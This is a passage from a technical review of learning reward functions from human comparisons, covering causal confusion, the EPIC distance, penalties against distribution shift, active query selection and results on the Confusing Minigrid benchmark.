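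More data clearly helped in Feeding, where success rose from about 1 attempt in 18 to 3 in 5. The larger dataset may have contained a few trajectories that went past the mouth, or it may have helped the network learn other parts of the reward, such as spilled food. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

In Reacher, success rose from 4 to 10 per cent, but the average true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7, compared with −5.6 for the policy trained on the true reward. The largest dataset produced the worst of the three policies by true reward. With only three runs per setting, the small rise in success could be chance.

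These results show that a learned reward can be badly wrong even after training on many comparisons. Whether more varied data would have corrected it remains untested, because no training set included such data. One test could draw 780 comparisons from either 40 or 324 trajectories, to separate the effect of variety from that of the number of comparisons. A second test could keep both numbers fixed and replace some ordinary trajectories with fast spins.

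The closest thing to such a test is a comparison of two ways of generating trajectories. One is to add noise to a finished expert, and the other is to save copies of a policy at successive stages of its training and record each copy. Tien and colleagues found no significant difference in performance, and in Reacher their own noise method did at least as well. But both methods produce attempts at the same task with varying skill. Neither produces a robot skilled at something else, such as spinning, which is what a policy becomes when it optimises a faulty reward. The result suggests that the two methods are interchangeable, but provides little evidence about data that differ from both.

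### Removing inputs and enlarging the network

Reacher's reward network received 13 numbers at each step, but only five of them affected the true reward. The other eight, which gave the joint angles, the joint speeds and the target's coordinates, were distractors. The policy's performance fell almost linearly as the researchers left more of them in. Removing all eight improved the policy dramatically but raised the reward model's held-out accuracy only slightly, so a developer choosing between the two models by accuracy would have had little idea how much the resulting policies differed.

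The researchers also estimated how far each policy had strayed from the reward model's training data. They trained a network, called a discriminator, to distinguish the states and actions in the training data from those the policy visited. The more confidently it does so, the larger the estimated Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. Removing the distractors lowered the estimate from 18.7 to 8.6 in Itch Scratching but raised it from 4.7 to 7.0 in Feeding. The Feeding result fits with that robot's main error, which involved an input it needed.

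The distractor result has been influential, and Hwang and colleagues start from it in their work on asking raters for reasons. Deleting inputs is a limited remedy, though, because the researchers knew which ones to remove from the formula for the true reward, and anyone who has that formula doesn't need to learn a reward.

Larger networks gave mixed results. The standard network had two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units. A network with three 256-unit layers, and more than ten times as many weights, performed worse when trained on the small datasets. With the largest training set, performance on Feeding improved steadily as the network grew, while performance on Reacher improved at first and then fell below its starting level. A bigger network can represent the true reward more closely, but also more of the wrong rewards that fit the same comparisons.

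### How close is a learned reward to the true one?

Held-out accuracy compares rewards only by their rankings, and training a policy tests the reward and the training algorithm together. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which compares two rewards directly.

The calculation first removes differences that can't change which policy is best. Some rewards differ only by a term of the form $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ for each move from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state and $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. Along a whole trajectory such terms cancel, apart from the ends. Once they are gone, EPIC takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewards over a chosen collection of moves and converts it to a distance:

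$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change the distance.

The choice of moves can change the result completely. The simplified feeding task, with its signed and absolute distances, illustrates this if the spoon's positions are spread evenly over each range:

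| Positions included | Correlation between the two rewards | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front to the mouth | 1 | 0 |
| 30 cm in front to 10 cm behind | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| 30 cm in front to 30 cm behind | 0 | 0.71 |
| The mouth to 30 cm behind | −1 | 1 |

*STARC* (2023) describes this geometrically. Each of the two rewards is written as a list of numbers, one per possible move, and each number is multiplied by the square root of how often that move occurs. The correlation is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. A move that never occurs has a weight of zero, so the rewards can differ on it by any amount without changing the correlation.

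Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits the damage from optimising the wrong reward. Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be the best policies for rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, and let $J_A$ measure a policy's value under $R_A$. Then

$$J_A(\pi_A)-J_A(\pi_B) \le \frac{16K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

The norm $\|R_A\|_2$ reflects the size of the rewards. $K$ must be large enough that neither policy, at any time step, makes any move more than $K$ times as often as that move appears in the chosen collection. If a policy makes some move half the time and the collection contains it once in a million, $K$ is at least 500,000 and the guarantee is practically useless. If the collection never contains the move, there is no guarantee.

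They built a reward called Mirage to expose this weakness. In a maze, it equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 when measured over an expert's moves, the same as their estimate of the true reward's distance from itself. Over random moves it was 0.017. Over a mixture of expert and random behaviour it was 0.397, because the expert's moves got round the wall and the random ones then reached the spot. A policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4, against −5.2 for one trained on the true reward.

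Tien and colleagues generated their trajectories with a similar mixture and cite this finding in its favour. The mixture exposed Mirage because random straying could reach the misleading spot, but random straying is much less likely to produce a fast spin. The mixture was therefore broad enough to expose one faulty reward but not the other, and it is hard to see how a developer could tell in advance which case applied. Rewards learned from comparisons do not always fail. In the maze, a policy trained on such a reward earned −5.6, almost as much as one trained on the true reward.

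In the experiments with larger networks, the accuracy of the learned reward also depended on which data it was measured on. The larger network was slightly closer to the true reward than the standard one on the reward model's training data (a distance of 0.210 against 0.233), but further away on the states visited during policy training (0.707 against 0.598). The correlation between the larger network's reward and the true reward fell from about 0.91 on the training data to roughly zero on the states the policy visited.

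### Penalising departures from the data

If a learned reward is reliable only near its training data, a natural response is to penalise the policy for moving away from that data. Tien and colleagues tried this by multiplying their discriminator's divergence estimate by a strength of 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10 and subtracting the product from the learned reward. They compared the results with those obtained without a penalty.

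With the penalty, the policies became worse. The discriminator behind it was also a neural network trained on limited data. The researchers had trained it to distinguish the reward model's data from an earlier policy's behaviour, and they did not update it as the new policy changed. The new policy could then reach states that resembled neither source, where the discriminator's output was as unreliable as the reward model's, so the policy could exploit the discriminator too.

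Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, had more success with a related penalty. They define a proxy as any reward that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions a base policy visits. A learned reward with good held-out accuracy will usually qualify. They prove that the proxy reward minus a suitable penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward over the base policy. The penalty can be weaker when the correlation is stronger.

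Their penalty compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. The usual penalty for language models compares only the actions chosen, so it can stay small even when the policy ends up in very different states. For example, a feeding robot that pushes slightly further at every step makes almost the same choices as before, but the spoon may end up behind the person's head.

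They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which rises much faster as a policy visits rare states more often. If a policy spends all its time on behaviour that the base policy produces a thousandth as often, the KL divergence is about 7 and the chi-squared divergence is 999. Policies therefore incur a much larger penalty for pursuing small chances of a very large error in the reward.

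Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and a language model trained from human feedback. Penalties based on visited states and actions improved the true reward in all four, and the chi-squared version was generally less sensitive to the chosen penalty strength. They also estimated the divergence with a discriminator, but kept training it alongside the policy, following a method from imitation learning. This continued training may explain much of the difference from the earlier failure. The results aren't directly comparable, however, because three of the four tasks used hand-written proxies, and none was the feeding robot or the spinning arm.

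## How can a learner choose which comparison to ask about?

If a rater compares the feeding robot stopping at the mouth with it overshooting, that one answer could nearly settle whether the reward should depend on signed or absolute distance. Active query selection is a way to find such informative comparisons before the rater spends time on less useful ones. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) adopted it for robots in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* because a learned reward depends strongly on the environments and trajectories that come up in training.

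### The query loop

The learner keeps a probability distribution over reward functions, called its belief. It scores each candidate comparison by how much it expects to learn from the answer, shows the highest-scoring one to the rater, and updates the belief. It then rescores the candidates, because the answer may have made some of them redundant.

The update follows Bayes' rule:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta) \propto P(q \mid Q, \theta)\; b(\theta).$$

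Here $b(\theta)$ is the probability the learner gives to reward $\theta$, $Q$ is the comparison and $q$ is the rater's answer. $P(q \mid Q,\theta)$ is the probability of that answer if $\theta$ were the rater's reward, and this probability usually comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. A reward gains probability if it made the answer likely and loses probability otherwise.

Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, use this loop for robots whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. They represent the belief about the weights with 1,000 samples and choose questions from 500,000 random pairs of trajectories. Planning the best sequence of questions is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for large problems. Learners therefore usually pick each question as if it were the last.

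### Two rewards and three comparisons

Suppose the learner gives absolute distance and signed distance a probability of 0.5 each. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the reward depend only on where the spoon stops, at one point per centimetre. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 2.94 points gives a trajectory a 95 per cent chance of winning. With distances rounded to the nearest centimetre, three possible comparisons are:

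| First trajectory stops | Second trajectory stops | First wins if absolute distance is right (%) | First wins if signed distance is right (%) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm in front | 5 cm in front | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| At the mouth | 3 cm behind | 95 | 5 | 0.71 |
| 10 cm in front | 10 cm in front, by another route | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The last column comes from a formula that Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, use to choose queries:

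$$I = H(q \mid Q) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(q \mid Q, \theta)\big].$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For an answer with probability $p$, it is $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which is 1 bit at even odds, 0.29 bits at 95 per cent and zero when the answer is certain. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the learner knew the rater's reward. The difference is how much the answer is expected to reduce the learner's uncertainty about the reward.

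When both rewards predict the same answer with 95 per cent confidence, the gain is 0.29 − 0.29 = 0 bits. When they predict opposite answers, the learner considers both answers equally likely, so the gain is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. Whichever answer the rater gives, the probability of the reward that predicted it rises from 0.5 to 0.95.

In the last comparison, the learner is again completely unsure which trajectory the rater will pick. But under either reward, the rater would pick each trajectory with probability 1/2, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 and the learner's belief doesn't change. A learner that chooses questions only by how hard their answers are to predict can therefore waste queries on ties.

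### Volume removal

The criterion that Sadigh and colleagues introduced in 2017, volume removal, has this weakness. It treats the belief as a volume spread over the possible rewards and looks for the question whose answer will cut away the most. Bıyık and Sadigh write it as

$$\max_Q \; \min\big\{\, \mathbb{E}_\theta[1-P(A \mid Q,\theta)],\;\; \mathbb{E}_\theta[1-P(B \mid Q,\theta)] \,\big\}.$$

$A$ and $B$ are the two answers, and $1-P(A \mid Q,\theta)$ is the share of reward $\theta$'s weight that answer $A$ would remove. The learner takes the smaller of the two averages so that a question scores well only if even the less helpful answer would remove a lot of weight. If the rater never made mistakes, each answer would eliminate some rewards entirely and leave the others untouched, so the best question would split the learner's belief in half.

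Volume removal can fail when the rater is noisy. The two answers' probabilities add up to one, so the score is the learner's predicted probability of the less likely answer. In the feeding example, the scores are 0.05, 0.5 and 0.5, so the coin toss scores as highly as the comparison that would nearly settle which reward is correct. An answer to the coin toss removes half the volume, but it does so by halving each reward's probability, and rescaling the probabilities to add up to one restores the original belief.

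Bıyık and colleagues prove that, under an averaged version of the score, no question scores higher than a pair of identical trajectories. They suggest that volume removal has worked in practice because the search for the best question is imperfect and tends to stop at a more useful one. Letting raters answer "about equal" also helps. With the setting used in the experiments, 46 per cent of answers to an identical pair would be "about equal", so the answers are no longer evenly spread and the pair no longer gets the top score.

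### The case for easy questions

Even when the options differ, volume removal can produce questions that people struggle to answer. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car learning how fast its owner likes to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles an hour. Asking the owner to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 would halve the range if the answer were reliable, but nobody could tell the two speeds apart.

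Information gain avoids such questions without a separate rule, because its second term subtracts the rater's own uncertainty. For the feeding robot, the size of the overshoot determines how easy the question is:

| Stop at the mouth compared with stopping | Chance of a mistaken answer (%) | Information gain (bits) | Volume removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm behind | 27 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 3 cm behind | 5 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
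| 6 cm behind | 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.5 |

A large difference between trajectories doesn't by itself make a comparison informative. Stopping 10 cm in front and stopping 10 cm behind are far apart, but if absolute distance is the true reward, the rater has no preference between them. The information gain from this comparison is only 0.31 bits.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues tested the two criteria on people. Fifteen used simulations of driving and of tossing an object into a basket, and 12 used a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each criterion, in random order. They rated the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also saw the behaviour that each learned reward produced, and preferred the behaviour based on information gain. Before answering, the participants ranked the features to make their answers more consistent, which raters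 in other settings may not do.

Whether a question counts as easy depends on the assumed model of the rater, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. In this model, ease depends only on the difference in reward, so a comparison of two long responses would count as easy if one contained a serious error, even if most raters would miss it.

Easy questions should be most useful early on, when the learner is choosing between very different rewards and a clear-cut comparison can separate them. In the simulations of Bıyık and colleagues, choosing questions by information gain reduced wrong answers most in the early questions. This is compatible with the Fisher information formula, under which the most informative comparisons leave the rater nearly undecided, because the formula describes a learner that already knows the weights roughly and is refining them. At that stage, all the rewards that are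 still plausible predict the same answer to a clear-cut question, so only close calls can separate them.

Information gain has less theory behind it than the researchers first thought. The 2019 paper claimed that choosing one question at a time would come close to the most informative sequence. The 2021 article states that information gain has no such guarantee, because it lacks a property called adaptive submodularity (roughly, that a question never becomes more valuable as other answers come in). Volume removal has a guarantee, but it applies to the volume before rescaling, so it reveals little about how well the robot learns.

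### Beliefs over neural networks

Keeping a belief over four or five feature weights is easy, but a neural reward model has thousands of adjustable numbers or more. Learners approximate the belief with a sample of $M$ networks. If $P_m(q)$ is the probability that network $m$ gives to answer $q$, and $\bar P(q)$ is the average over the sample, then

$$I \approx \frac1M \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_q P_m(q)\, \log_2 \frac{P_m(q)}{\bar P(q)}.$$

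The most familiar way to get a sample is to train several networks, called an ensemble, on the same answers from different random starting points. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a version for language models that takes less compute. A large pretrained model, which stays frozen, turns each response into a list of numbers, and several small networks turn that list into rewards. The standard deviation of their rewards measures the uncertainty. Chen and colleagues draw sample networks from a Bayesian neural network, which has a normal distribution for each weight instead of a single value.

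Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, restrict the belief to 200 directions in which the network's weights varied during an initial round of training. They keep a normal distribution over those directions and update it with an extended Kalman filter. Each update uses only the newest answer, which made the method about five times as fast as a five-member ensemble. But a normal distribution has only one peak. Zhou and Biyik note that it would be a poor fit for raters who want different things, and it may also be a poor fit for two very different explanations of one rater's answers.

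Many learners that use ensembles, including the one Christiano and colleagues built in 2017, choose queries by disagreement instead of information gain. Zhou and Biyik define disagreement as the variance in which trajectory the members expect to win. With five members, a three-to-two split has the highest variance. That variance is the same whether the members are 95 or 51 per cent confident, but the information gain is 0.69 bits in the first case and 0.0003 in the second. The gain is much smaller in the second case because the split mostly reflects a near tie between the trajectories rather than a conflict between the members' rewards.

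Zhou and Biyik compared the criteria on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 questions per run and answers drawn from the Bradley-Terry formula. They tried five ways of approximating the belief, and information gain was the only criterion that did at least as well as random questions with all five. However, they judged the rewards by how well they fit held-out comparisons, and a confused reward can also fit those well.

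### When no candidate separates the rivals

A learner can only choose comparisons among the trajectories it has. If every recorded spoon movement stops in front of the face, every comparison has an information gain of zero, so no selection criterion can rank them usefully.

A stopping rule can hide a lack of useful candidate questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for asking each question from its information gain and stop when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. This saves raters' time once the robot has learned what it needs, but a robot with no useful candidates would stop too. The learner can tell the two situations apart by checking how uncertain it still is about the reward. In the feeding example, it would still have one bit of uncertainty even though the best available question scored zero, a sign that it needs different trajectories.

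A broader pool could include recordings from other tasks, clumsy human operators or policies trained for other purposes. A large pool can still lack breadth, since even 500,000 pairs of random movements might contain no fast spin of the Reacher arm. The learner can also generate new trajectories to fill such gaps, as Sadigh and colleagues did for driving.

A broad pool also includes questions that don't matter. Information gain counts every disagreement between rewards, including those that never change which policy is best. If two rewards disagree only about which of two terrible spills is worse, a question about the spills can still score close to one bit.

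### When the true reward is missing

Suppose the rater wants the spoon to stop 5 cm in front of the mouth, so that the patient can lean forward to take the food. The learner still considers only the signed-distance and absolute-distance rewards. Both predict, with 99.3 per cent confidence, that the rater will prefer a stop at the mouth to a stop 5 cm short of it. The information gain from this comparison is zero, so the learner never asks about it, even though the answer would expose its mistake.

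Asking about that comparison anyway wouldn't fix the belief. The rater would choose the stop 5 cm short, and both rewards gave that answer a probability of 0.7 per cent. Bayes' rule compares the rewards only with each other, so each would stay at 0.5. The comparison between the mouth and an overshoot would favour absolute distance, because the rater dislikes overshooting even more than stopping at the mouth. After a few such answers, the learner would be almost certain of a wrong reward.

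One remedy is to consider more kinds of reward function. Biyik, Huynh and colleagues replace the weighted sum of features with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions, in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*. A Gaussian process typically assumes that similar trajectories have similar rewards, but it doesn't fix the shape of the relationship in advance, so it could learn a peak at 5 cm. No choice of function will help, though, if the rater is judging something absent from the inputs, such as the temperature of the food when the inputs contain only positions.

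The learner can also choose some questions at random, instead of by expected information, and use them to check its predictions. A single answer that is very unlikely under every candidate reward could be a mistake by the rater, but several in a row would suggest that the true reward is not among the candidates. The check works only if the random questions include cases where the predictions fail, so it also depends on how broad the pool of questions is.

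### When every ensemble member relies on the correlate

Causal confusion creates a further difficulty, because the learner can be confident in the wrong reward before it asks its first question. Suppose earlier comparisons have left it with a probability of 0.999 on signed distance and 0.001 on absolute distance. The comparison between the mouth and a 3 cm overshoot would still separate them, with each reward 95 per cent confident in its own prediction. But the learner now expects the overshoot to win with probability

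$$0.999 \times 0.95 + 0.001 \times 0.05 = 0.9491.$$

The entropy of that prediction is 0.2902 bits, and 0.2864 bits would remain if the learner knew the reward. Asking about this comparison therefore gains about 0.004 bits of information, compared with 0.71 when the two rewards were equally likely. Any question that gains 0.1 bits, perhaps one about how much the rater minds spilled food, would rank well above this one.

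A few answers would correct the error, but the learner has little reason to ask for them. Each answer in favour of stopping at the mouth multiplies the odds on absolute distance, the right reward, by 19. One answer raises its probability from 0.1 to 1.9 per cent, two raise it to 27 per cent and three to 87 per cent.

An ensemble can do worse than this idealised learner. If all its members use signed distance, the average prediction matches each member's prediction and the information gain is zero. If the members were independent draws from the belief above, at least one would use absolute distance only 0.5 per cent of the time in an ensemble of five, and about 10 per cent of the time in an ensemble of 100. Real members have the same training data and usually the same architecture, so they may agree even more often. Small networks built on one frozen language model also share its weaknesses.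 If that model doesn't represent truthfulness separately from fluency, the networks can't disagree about which one the rater values.

*Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) shows the same failure in classification. In a simulation with one causal feature and one correlated feature, the correlation tilted the learned boundary between the two classes, leaving a large region where the classifier was confident and wrong. Choosing the points nearest the boundary meant asking mostly about cases the classifier already got right.

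The learner can make the ensemble members differ on purpose by training them to fit all the recorded answers while disagreeing as much as possible on trajectories that nobody has rated. One member might then use signed distance and another absolute distance, so the question that separates them would again score highly. This requires unrated trajectories on which the two rewards differ. It can also make the members disagree about things no rater cares about, so the learner will use some questions to rule out absurd rewards.

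A learner can also ask about a more varied set of trajectories. To choose ten questions at once, Bıyık and Sadigh take the 200 highest-scoring candidates, then repeatedly find the two most similar and drop the lower-scoring one. This avoids asking nearly the same question ten times, but a separating question that scores 0.004 bits would probably never be among those 200. Choosing for variety alone could select it, though Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues warn that such methods also risk picking outliers.

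Their own solution uses records of where each example came from, such as the camera or hospital that produced an image. They average the classifier's uncertainty over each source and request more labels from the most uncertain sources. They tested this on images of handwritten digits whose colour usually matched the label, with the correlation reversed in one of four sources. The method needed 106 labels to reach 70 per cent accuracy on the group it classified least accurately. Sampling the sources equally took 360, and choosing the most uncertain individual images took 736. The advantage shrank as the researchers mixed images with the usual and reversed correlations within each source.

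For a reward model, the source could be the policy or environment that produced a trajectory. But the score would need to change, because Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues average the entropy of each sampled model's own prediction, which is the term that information gain subtracts. This average is a reasonable guide for images with clear labels, where an unsure classifier usually has something to learn. For comparisons, it would favour sources full of near-identical trajectories, the same flaw that volume removal has. Averaging the information gain instead would avoid this, but would still give zero if every ensemble member agreed.

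Even after the learner asks the right question, the answer may have little effect on a neural network. If the network gave the rater's choice a 5 per cent chance, raising that to 95 per cent improves the log-likelihood by about 2.9. If the same change lowered the log-likelihood of 1,000 earlier answers by 0.01 each, the total loss of 10 would outweigh that gain, so training would treat the surprising answer as noise. *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2026) addresses this problem in active learning generally. It uses the queried examples to revise the prior, the assumptions the model starts from, instead of only adding them to the training data.

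## Has choosing comparisons actively reduced confusion in tests?

Few experiments have tested active querying against causal confusion, and their results are mixed. In imitation learning, where a system copies an expert's actions, researchers have identified the causal features outright by choosing questions well. For learned rewards, Chen and colleagues, who devised the glass-of-water task, ran the most direct test. Choosing single comparisons by information gain did no better in their tests than choosing at random, but a method that also ranked the trajectories probably did better.

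### The precedent in imitation learning

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine give the example of a network that learns to drive by predicting a human driver's actions from a camera image. The image includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that brakes when the light is on predicts the recorded actions well, but it fails on the road because the light stays off until the car brakes. The network drives better when the dashboard is covered, even though it then has less information.

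Their remedy starts by describing each observation as a list of $n$ separate factors, such as the pedestrian and the light. Any subset of the factors could be what the expert responds to, so there are $2^n$ candidate explanations, which they call causal graphs. One network learns a policy for every graph:

$$\pi_G(X) = f\big([X \odot G,\; G]\big).$$

$X$ is the list of factors, and $G$ has a 1 for each factor the policy may use and a 0 for each factor it may not. The operator $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so forbidden factors become zero. The network also receives $G$, so it can distinguish a hidden factor from one that is actually zero. During training, the researchers repeatedly draw new graphs at random.

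On the recorded drives, a policy that relies on the pedestrian and a policy that relies on the light nearly always agree. The researchers therefore let a mixture of the policies act, which produces new situations, such as a pedestrian ahead while the light is off. They pick the situations in which the policies disagree most and ask the expert what to do. The expert brakes for the pedestrian whether or not the light is on, which counts against every graph whose policy brakes only when the light is on. The researchers measure disagreement as the average KL divergence between each policy and the mixture. If all graphs are equally likely, this equals the information gain from the expert's answer.

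When no expert is available, the policies can act, and the total reward each one earns shows how good its graph is. Thirty factors allow more than a billion graphs, too many to try separately, so the researchers fit a weight for each factor that estimates how much better policies do when they can use it. They then sample graphs that contain high-weight factors more often.

The researchers tested this on simulated control tasks, adding the previous action to the inputs as a correlate. Both expert queries and trial runs recovered the correct graph in MountainCar, where a car must climb a hill, and Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot. Trial runs needed only tens of episodes. DAgger, a standard method that repeatedly asks the expert about states the learner visits, needed hundreds of queries to match the expert-query version on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. On three Atari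 games, trial runs improved the policies substantially, but expert queries were ineffective. The researchers suggest that agreement with an expert is an imperfect proxy for reward.

With random masks, unlike in an ordinary ensemble, there is always some disagreement for a query to settle, because half of the graphs hide any given correlate. This holds even if an unrestricted network would rely on the correlate completely. Reward models could use masks in the same way, but the trial runs are harder to adapt because they depend on the true reward, which a reward learner doesn't have. Masks also need the factors to be separate. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled MountainCar's inputs so that each number mixed several factors, the return after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165. A later method, in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), varies the system's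 starting state to find confusing observations and masks them, without needing expert queries or a known reward.

### Six tasks with a planted correlate

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called Confusing Minigrid, in which an agent moves around a small grid. Each of its six tasks has a correlate that a reward model could mistake for the goal:

| Task | What the agent should do | Correlate in the data |
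|---|---|---|
| Empty | Walk to the goal square | Still water in the glass |
| Dynamic Obstacles | Walk to the goal among obstacles that appear at random | Still water in the glass |
| Lava | Reach the goal through a gap in a row of lava | Still water in the glass |
| Lava-Position | The same, with a goal that can move | The goal's usual position |
| Go to Door | Stand beside the goal door, one of four | The upper wall |
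| Fetch | Pick up a key and not another object | Yellow |

In the last three tasks, the training environments use the misleading arrangement 90 per cent of the time, whereas in testing the goal or the colours vary freely. The water-glass tasks are the same in training and testing, and the confusion comes from the choice of recorded trajectories. Trajectories with low returns, which could show an agent stopping away from the goal, make up at most 10 per cent of the pool, a limit the researchers set to imitate settings in which failures are costly to record. They included Dynamic Obstacles partly because an obstacle can stop the agent anywhere, which should make it easier for the reward model to learn to tell stopping from reaching the goal.

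### How IMPEC works

The researchers' own method is the Information-Guided Preference Chain, or IMPEC. It keeps a chain of trajectories sorted from best to worst and extends it as follows:

1. Fit a Bayesian neural network to an initial set of randomly chosen comparisons.
2. For each trajectory outside the chain, estimate how much the network would learn from finding out its rank, and choose the trajectory with the highest expected gain.
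3. Predict that trajectory's reward, with a margin for uncertainty, and ask the rater to compare it with the chain members closest to the two ends of the predicted range.
4. Continue with further comparisons until its place is clear. Trajectories that the rater considers equal share a place.
5. Record that the new trajectory loses to everything above it and beats everything below it, then retrain the network and repeat.

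The second step needs a probability for each rank. IMPEC uses a loose approximation,

$$P(\text{rank } i) \;\propto\; P(\tau_i \text{ beats } \tau)\; P(\tau \text{ beats } \tau_{i+1}),$$

where $\tau$ is the new trajectory and $\tau_i$ and $\tau_{i+1}$ are neighbours in the chain. The rest is the information gain formula with ranks in place of single answers.

Ranking produces many training labels from few questions. The chain holds up to 30 trajectories. If the rater is consistent and there are no ties, binary search can sort all 30 with at most 119 comparisons, and the resulting order implies a label for each of the 435 pairs. The implied labels add no information, but they change the balance of the training data. If an agent stands still in a corner and the rater ranks that trajectory last, it adds 29 labels, which are less likely to be lost as noise in training than a single label. This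 may be why ranking helps, although the experiments don't isolate the effect.

### Returns on the six tasks

Chen and colleagues compared IMPEC with random comparisons and with two ordinary active methods, information gain and volume removal. They allowed each method 300 questions, or 600 on the harder tasks, Lava-Position and Go to Door. IMPEC used 150 of its 300 questions for random comparisons and 150 for sorting. On the harder tasks, it used 400 for random comparisons and 200 for sorting. The researchers then trained a policy on each learned reward and measured its true return, averaged over five runs. The p-value is the probability of an advantage over random comparisons at least as large as IMPEC's if the two methods were equally good.

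| Task | Random | Information gain | Volume removal | IMPEC | p-value for IMPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 12.90 | 7.33 | 14.66 | 18.13 | 0.10 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 7.17 | 5.34 | 4.06 | 11.78 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.70 | 13.33 | 9.75 | 17.65 | 0.08 |
| Lava-Position | 3.51 | 3.60 | 4.66 | 7.21 | 0.01 |
| Fetch | 10.60 | 9.93 | 10.80 | 11.52 | 0.26 |
| Go to Door | 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.68 | 1.67 | 0.37 |

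Ordinary information gain scored below random selection on four of the six tasks, but its differences from random selection could easily be chance, as could those of volume removal. Returns varied widely between runs, depending on whether the reward model had learned the goal or the correlate. On Lava, returns with random comparisons had a standard deviation of 12.8, larger than their mean, compared with 2.0 for IMPEC.

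For IMPEC, only the result on Lava-Position would pass the usual threshold of 0.05. Pooling all six results with Fisher's method, a standard way to combine independent tests, gives a p-value of about 0.005, so IMPEC probably beats random comparisons on at least some of these tasks. But the same team designed both the method and the benchmark, and nobody knows how well the advantage would carry over to tasks they didn't design.

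### Selection or ranking?

To find out which part of IMPEC matters, the researchers removed its components in turn and ran each version 25 times. They counted a run as a failure if the final policy's average return was 10 or less.

| Version | Failed runs out of 25 | p-value against random comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Full IMPEC | 2 | 0.082 |
| Without the labels implied by the ranking | 3 | 0.161 |
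| Without active selection | 4 | 0.267 |
| Without ranking (ordinary information gain) | 6 | 0.557 |
| Random comparisons | 6 | – |

Active selection on its own did not reduce failures. Adding ranking to random selection reduced them from six to four, and adding active selection as well reduced them to two. This suggests that active selection helps only when combined with ranking, but each reduction is a difference of only two runs. Even the difference between full IMPEC and random comparisons, two failures against six, is weak evidence. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.12.

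More random comparisons also solved the problem eventually. Some runs still failed with 900 comparisons, and the results became as stable as IMPEC's only with 1,500. Chen and colleagues describe this as ten times IMPEC's data, but they count only its 150 initial comparisons. The rater answered 300 questions in total for IMPEC, so it needed a fifth as many answers, which is still a large saving.

The improvement with random data also implies that the pool contained enough trajectories to expose the correlate. IMPEC chose only among recorded trajectories, so the experiment tested how well it could find rare evidence already in the pool.

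The answers were also simulated and contained little noise, and the researchers acknowledge that IMPEC may be sensitive to noise. Placing a trajectory in a long chain takes about five comparisons. If each answer had an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, 23 per cent of placements would involve at least one mistake. Because the method saves comparisons by inferring many labels from each answer, a mistake in the first comparison could put the trajectory in the wrong half of the chain and generate a dozen or more false labels.

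### Do learners find the examples that separate the features?

Returns don't show which trajectories a method selected. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) examined selections directly, though for classifiers rather than reward models. One of its datasets, Waterbirds, consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In the training set, 95 per cent of water birds appear over water and 95 per cent of land birds over land, so a classifier can do well using only the background.

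The researchers repeatedly asked for labels on the images the classifier was least confident about. These included far more mismatched birds and backgrounds than random selection would have found. On a balanced test set, accuracy was 11 points higher than with random selection, and about 25 points higher on mismatched images. Active selection reached random selection's final accuracy with a fifth of the labels. On a second dataset, where images with people tended to show buildings and images without people tended to show trees, the gain was only 2 points.

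Active selection helped classifiers that had been pretrained on a large collection of other images, but untrained networks gained nothing or did worse. Tamkin and colleagues found that bird type and background were much easier to separate in the pretrained networks' internal representations, which may explain the difference.

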